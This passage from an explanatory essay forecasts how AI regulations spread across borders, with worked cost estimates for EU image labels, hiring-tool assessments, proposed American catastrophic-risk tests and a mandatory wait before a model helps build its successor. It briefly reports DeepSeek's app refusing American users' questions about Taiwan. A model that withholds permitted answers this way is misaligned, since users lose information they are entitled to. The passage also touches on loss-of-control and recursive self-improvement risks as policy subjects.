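| Chatbot notices on most websites worldwide | Brookings | Duty began in August 2026; too early to judge |
| Bans mostly confined to the EU | Siegmann and Anderljung; Brookings | Probably right, on thin evidence |
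| Levelling up on some general-purpose models | Siegmann and Anderljung | Right about the outcome, doubtful about the cause |
| The Act spreads along with its weak protection of rights | Almada and Radu | Little sign so far |
| Few governments copy the Act | CEPA | Mostly right |

The forecast about general-purpose models is the hardest to judge. Developers usually offer the same tested model in Europe and the United States, as Siegmann and Anderljung expected. Siegmann and Anderljung were also right that the EU might add rules for these models, a possibility many people hadn't considered in 2022. But the Act now covers much of what developers do to these models anywhere in the world, and the largest developers had adopted testing and safety frameworks before the duties began. The forecast was right about the outcome, but voluntary levelling up to EU law seems to explain only a small part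 of it.

Siegmann and Anderljung also compared the EU with its rivals. They thought the United States was unlikely to pass stricter laws, and Congress hasn't. They paid less attention to the possibility that California, New York and the White House would each set standards for the same few companies. They also wrote that Chinese rules might reach other countries through exports by Chinese firms, as happened when DeepSeek's app refused to answer American users' questions about Taiwan.

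Brookings' prediction of a limited effect fits the record so far, but most of the rules don't apply yet, so any forecast of little change would fit. Engler's bolder claim about chatbot notices can now be tested by opening the same shops' and airlines' websites from Germany and from several countries that don't require such notices. The test should leave out services such as ChatGPT, which are so obviously AI that the Act doesn't require a notice.

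Almada and Radu's warning applies only if the Act spreads, so it hasn't really been tested. South Korea adopted the EU's vocabulary but left out the heavy pre-launch checks, which is a different problem from the one they described. Switzerland, according to CEPA, is changing its laws to follow a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights instead of copying the Act. Almada and Radu had feared that the EU would model that treaty too closely on the Act, so the Swiss laws may show whether they were right.

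For high-risk systems, a fair test would have to leave out products on the EU market before December 2027, since those are largely exempt. It would take hiring tools or credit models first launched after that deadline and compare the versions offered in Europe with those offered in a country with no similar law.

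## Forecasting a particular AI rule and checking the result

To forecast how a company will respond to an AI rule, begin with whom the rule binds. Someone who begins with the company's reputation can spend a long time predicting whether it will volunteer for something the law already requires. The steps work best in this order:

1. Find the trigger, such as selling a model, training one or using one internally. If the law already covers the company's conduct everywhere, it has nothing left to level up.
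2. Find the layer. The company may have to change how it is organised, the model itself or the way it offers the model to users.
3. Describe the second version in one sentence. If you can't describe what the company would do differently elsewhere, it probably won't split.
4. Estimate a low and a high figure for N(c − b), the cost of giving customers elsewhere the compliant version, and for F + R, the cost and risk of keeping two versions. If the two ranges overlap, the arithmetic doesn't settle the question.
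5. Look up the closest case in the record and ask how it differs.
6. Consider withholding, which is likely only if the company would earn less in the strict market than the cheaper way of staying there costs.
7. State a probability, and a range that shows how far it could reasonably move.
8. Name the observation that would settle the forecast, with a date, before looking at what the company has done.

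The table gives the results for four rules, one of which has two parts. The rules on testing and waiting are proposals, so those forecasts assume that Congress passes them. The probabilities are judgements, and the dollar figures in the explanations below are invented.

| Rule | Forecast | Probability | Range | Assumption that moves it most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American tests for catastrophic risk | A developer finishes the tests before selling the model in Japan | 80% | 60–90% | How long the tests take |
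| EU hidden mark in images | A large image service also marks images in countries with no such rule | 90% | 80–97% | Whether the provider runs the model itself |
| EU visible label on deepfakes | An advertiser keeps the label in those countries | 15% | 5–30% | How much the label reduces sales |
| EU conformity assessment for a hiring tool | The supplier completes it for most models its American customers use | 10% | 3–25% | Whether Americans and Europeans share models |
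| American wait before a model helps build its successor | A leading American developer moves its main research abroad within two years | 3% | 1–8% | Whether the law covers research abroad |

### Tests for catastrophic risk before release

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Suppose Congress requires these tests for any model that a company offers to Americans, but Japan doesn't.

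An American launch triggers the requirement, which applies to the model. The test results also hold for the model in Japan, so the chance that the tests will eventually cover the Japanese product is about 97 percent. The developer's main choice is whether to launch in Japan while the tests are still running.

If the new model would earn $1–5 million a day more abroad than the older ones do, and testing takes 14 to 60 days, holding back the foreign launch costs $14–300 million. Launching early carries perhaps a 5 percent chance that the tests will reveal a serious danger in a model already on sale, which might cost the company $1–10 billion. That adds $50–500 million to R, so waiting is usually the better choice.

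There is some reason for doubt, because Google and Anthropic both launched chatbots elsewhere months before offering them in the EU. But here the strict market is the developer's home and probably its largest market, which also makes the developer very unlikely to withhold the model there.

If the tests took six months, waiting would cost $180–900 million, and the probability would fall to about 45 percent. A long queue is possible. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a similar OpenAI proposal because most of the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors it relied on didn't exist yet.

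Large fines would have a limited effect on this forecast. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic wants penalties tied to a company's worldwide revenue. Such penalties would give a developer a strong reason to finish the tests before an American launch, but no direct reason to delay a Japanese launch that the law didn't cover. If the law let the government block a release in every country, a developer that delayed its Japanese launch would only be obeying the law.

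A forecaster can settle the forecast by comparing the date the model passed the American tests with the date it first went on sale in Japan, after checking that both dates refer to the same version.

### Labels on generated images

The EU's hidden mark and its visible deepfake label bind different companies, so they need separate forecasts.

Suppose a large image service runs its model on its own servers and makes 5 billion images a year for customers in countries with no marking rule. At $0.0001 to $0.001 an image, marking them all would cost $0.5–5 million. Switching the mark off by country might cost $1–3 million in engineering and testing, plus $4–47 million in expected penalties and lost trust when unmarked images reached Europe. Marking everything is therefore cheaper, or at worst costs about the same.

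The forecast would fall to about 60 percent if it included companies that host image models anyone can download. These companies can remove the software that adds the mark, and many are too small to worry much about their reputation in Europe.

The costs are different for an advertiser that uses a realistic AI-generated scene in Germany and Mexico, if Mexico doesn't require a label. Keeping the label in Mexico might lose the advertiser $0.5–5 million in profit if shoppers trust the advert less. Leaving it off would cost less, perhaps $50,000 to $400,000 including the risk of complaints, because the company already makes a separate advert in Spanish. If tests showed that shoppers didn't care about the label, the probability that the advertiser would keep it in Mexico would rise to about 50 percent.

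The forecast for the hidden mark also needs a second probability, that EU law was the main reason for the mark. Google and OpenAI began marking images years before the EU's duty applied, so finding a marked image in Mexico in June 2027 wouldn't show that the duty had any effect there. For a large provider chosen at random, this second probability is perhaps 20 percent. A better test would use only providers that weren't marking images before the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Checkers should download the original files, because social networks often remove metadata from uploaded images.

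### A conformity assessment for a hiring tool

This forecast is for a tool launched in 2028, because tools on the EU market before December 2027 are largely exempt. The supplier is American and has 60 models for employers in the United States and others for Europe.

In the second version, the supplier would sell the American models without the full checks or the declaration that they meet EU requirements. Fully checking each American model might cost $10,000 to $100,000, or $0.6–6 million in total. A lighter process, including the legal risk, might cost $0.5–3 million in total.

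These ranges overlap, so the forecast has to rely more on the record. Among American websites that promised Europeans most of the GDPR requirements Frankenreiter checked, 19 percent promised Americans as much. The hiring forecast should be below 19 percent, because the supplier has to pay for each model and an American employer has no legal use for the declaration.

If American and European employers used the same models, the supplier would have to assess those models anyway, and the probability would rise above 90 percent. Demand from employers could also raise it, because an employer facing a discrimination lawsuit might value evidence that the supplier had tested the tool. Some suppliers could charge enough for that evidence to recover the cost of testing.

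The supplier might also leave Europe. If it expected to earn only $300,000 a year there after complying, it would lose money even with the cheapest way of staying, which costs $500,000.

By the end of 2029, someone checking the forecast could ask the supplier which model versions its EU declaration covers and compare them with the versions named in American customers' contracts or logs. Two customers may see identical screens even if the supplier has assessed only one of the models behind them.

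### A compulsory wait before a model helps build its successor

AI companies already use their models to write code and filter training data. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants a law to stop them from going as far as "full recursive self-improvement", in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next one, without human intervention or understanding. The proposal, quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

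Researchers' activity inside the company triggers the rule. Customers in every country could buy the same model during the wait, so there would be no separate product for any one market. The company could vary only where the research happens, for example by giving a team in another country access to the model while its Californian staff waited. The main question is therefore whether the company would move research elsewhere.

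The wait sets research back by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using older models. The progress lost is roughly the length of the wait multiplied by (1 − v), where v is the speed of research with the older models divided by its speed with the new one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). If a company lost all that help, v would be about 0.5.

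| Length of wait | v = 0.9 | v = 0.75 | v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 6 days lost | 15 days lost | 30 days lost |
| 90 days | 9 days lost | 23 days lost | 45 days lost |
| 1 year | 37 days lost | 91 days lost | 183 days lost |

A new model that helped far more than the previous one could push v below 0.5. Even so, a loss of 45 days is close to a delay Anthropic has accepted voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

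Suppose a developer goes through two waits a year and each lost day costs it $10–50 million. Waits of 60 to 90 days would then cost it between $120 million and $4.5 billion a year. Moving its main research abroad might cost $3–15 billion a year for new staff, buildings and computing, and the move itself would delay the company by more than the wait. Few companies would move unless the agency made the wait much longer.

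A company that already has a large laboratory abroad avoids most of those costs. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, so if the law covered only research on American soil, Google could let its British staff use a new model immediately. There is perhaps a 50 percent chance, with a range of 30 to 70 percent, that at least one developer would do something like this. If the law covered a company's research everywhere, a foreign office wouldn't help, and the company would have to move beyond the reach of American courts and probably stop selling in the United States.

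Moving research between American states would be much cheaper. Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). If California required 180 days and Texas kept the federal 60, a developer might move a team to Austin. The forecast therefore has to specify which border it covers as well as which company.

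Another question to forecast is whether companies that the law didn't bind would wait voluntarily. Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it would wait 14 days, about a sixth to a quarter of what Amodei proposed for the law. It can still use the model for safety and security work in that time, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and criticises Amodei for being unwilling to wait longer without guarantees that rivals will do the same. If a company that publicly supports the rule will wait only 14 days without such guarantees, the chance that a developer outside the law's reach would voluntarily wait 60 is probably below 5 percent.

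Outsiders can't see when researchers start using a model. An evaluator with access to the company's internal records could publish the date training ended and the date each research site first used the model to improve later models. Without that access, nobody could reliably settle this forecast.

### Running the same test in several markets

For rules that affect what users receive, the most direct check is to send the same requests from several countries. Smeets and colleagues did this for cookie notices by connecting through a VPN. They also recorded cookies before a visitor made any choice, after the visitor accepted or refused, and after the visitor withdrew consent. An AI test should likewise check what happens after a user makes a choice. If a chatbot offers a setting that keeps conversations out of training, for example, the tester should switch it on, log out and see whether it is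 still on at the next login.

A VPN changes only the network address, so a test from a single laptop can miss a regional version that depends on the user's account or phone. Having people in each country test with local accounts and devices is safer.

Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so one answer from each country proves little. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 50 risky requests from Germany and 20 of 50 from Canada. The difference is 20 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 19 points, so the result is barely statistically significant. With 200 requests from each country, the margin falls to about 10 points. Testers should also compare two accounts in the same country, because companies often test changes on only some users.

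To find where a difference comes from, testers can record the model's name, version and settings, and send the same requests through the API. If the API gives similar answers in both countries but the app doesn't, the company is probably changing a filter or an instruction in the app rather than the model. If the version names differ, one country may have received an update earlier, and testers should repeat the comparison a few weeks later.

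Licences and terms of use can reveal limits that a test would miss, such as Meta's exclusion of Europeans from the Llama 3.2 licence. Reading only the main document can miss some of these limits. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, found that chatbot providers put regional rules in separate policies, in sections of the main policy and in supplementary documents. In February 2025 xAI moved Europeans' privacy rights from its main policy to an addendum, so someone who compared only the main policy before and after would have thought those rights had disappeared.

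Dates help narrow down why a company changed its policy. Tao and colleagues used archived web pages to compare policy changes with 18 product launches and regulatory actions. OpenAI added explanations of its legal basis for using data a month after Italy blocked ChatGPT, and xAI added a European section nearly three months after Ireland's regulator took X to court. But providers also rewrote their policies when they launched products, and Tao and colleagues warn that matching dates don't prove cause. A checker should note when lawmakers proposed the rule, when they adopted it and when it began to apply, since companies may act early. Comparing similar companies that the rule didn't affect also helps, because the law is a less likely explanation if they made the same change in the same month.

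### Why counting mentions misleads

Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports that 47 percent of the companies citing the AI Act are based outside the EU, according to a July 2026 Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies. It also reports that the foundation called this share evidence of a Brussels Effect.

The 47 percent represents only about 96 companies, or 3 percent of the sample. Just 13 percent of the sample had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53 percent of those companies cited the Act. About 34 of the 96 companies, or 35 percent, were American.

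The analysis also counted what companies disclosed and did not test whether they had changed a product. The Brussels Times treated the figure as a sign of the Act's global effect, but noted in the same article that some firms had responded to earlier EU rules by redesigning only their EU-facing services. Those firms would also have good reason to mention the rules in their disclosures.

Figures on what companies do are much lower. Hajdari reports that 12.4 percent of companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions. In another report from the same project, 72 percent did not assess AI's impact, according to Thomson Reuters. These figures also come from public information, so they miss anything companies do without announcing it.

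Counting mentions can also make a law look less influential than it is. Tao and colleagues studied documents up to August 2025 from 11 chatbot providers in five countries. They found that GDPR terms such as "data controller", which five providers used, had lasted. Only the French company Mistral referred to the AI Act, in a supplementary document.

The Act may still have had an effect. The study ended the month the duties for general-purpose models began, and those duties mostly concern technical documentation, copyright and safety, which a company has little reason to discuss in a privacy policy. Some providers had also begun replacing the names of laws with broader phrases. OpenAI, for example, changed references to California's privacy act to "local law". Such an edit would lower a count of named laws even if every user kept the same rights.

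The GDPR wording is also weak evidence of levelling up, because some of it is addressed only to Europeans. OpenAI and xAI, for instance, have separate European documents. Wording can also spread because lawyers copy it. Tao and colleagues found a clause about user feedback in xAI's and Alibaba's policies that closely resembled an earlier one from Anthropic. If companies copy GDPR terms in the same way, a provider's policy may contain European language even though nobody there decided to give other customers European rights.

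### Common errors

A common error is to count legally required compliance as voluntary. Hajdari's article opens by stating that the non-EU companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it, but later describes how the Act applies outside the EU. To avoid this error, the checker has to find a product or group of customers the law doesn't cover and see what the company does there.

Another mistake is to generalise from the largest firms. Hajdari names Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI as companies that have aligned with parts of the EU's Code of Practice, but 87 percent of the companies in the same data had no formal AI framework. A forecast about a hiring-software firm with 30 employees should start from what similar suppliers have done, even if that evidence is thinner.

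People also credit a law with changes that competition or customers caused. Amodei describes how competition for recruits can cause such changes. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Suppose several developers adopt a 14-day wait in 2027 to attract researchers, and Congress requires 60 days from 2028. The law could explain at most the other 46 days, but a checker would need a record of each company's waiting period from before the law passed to know that.
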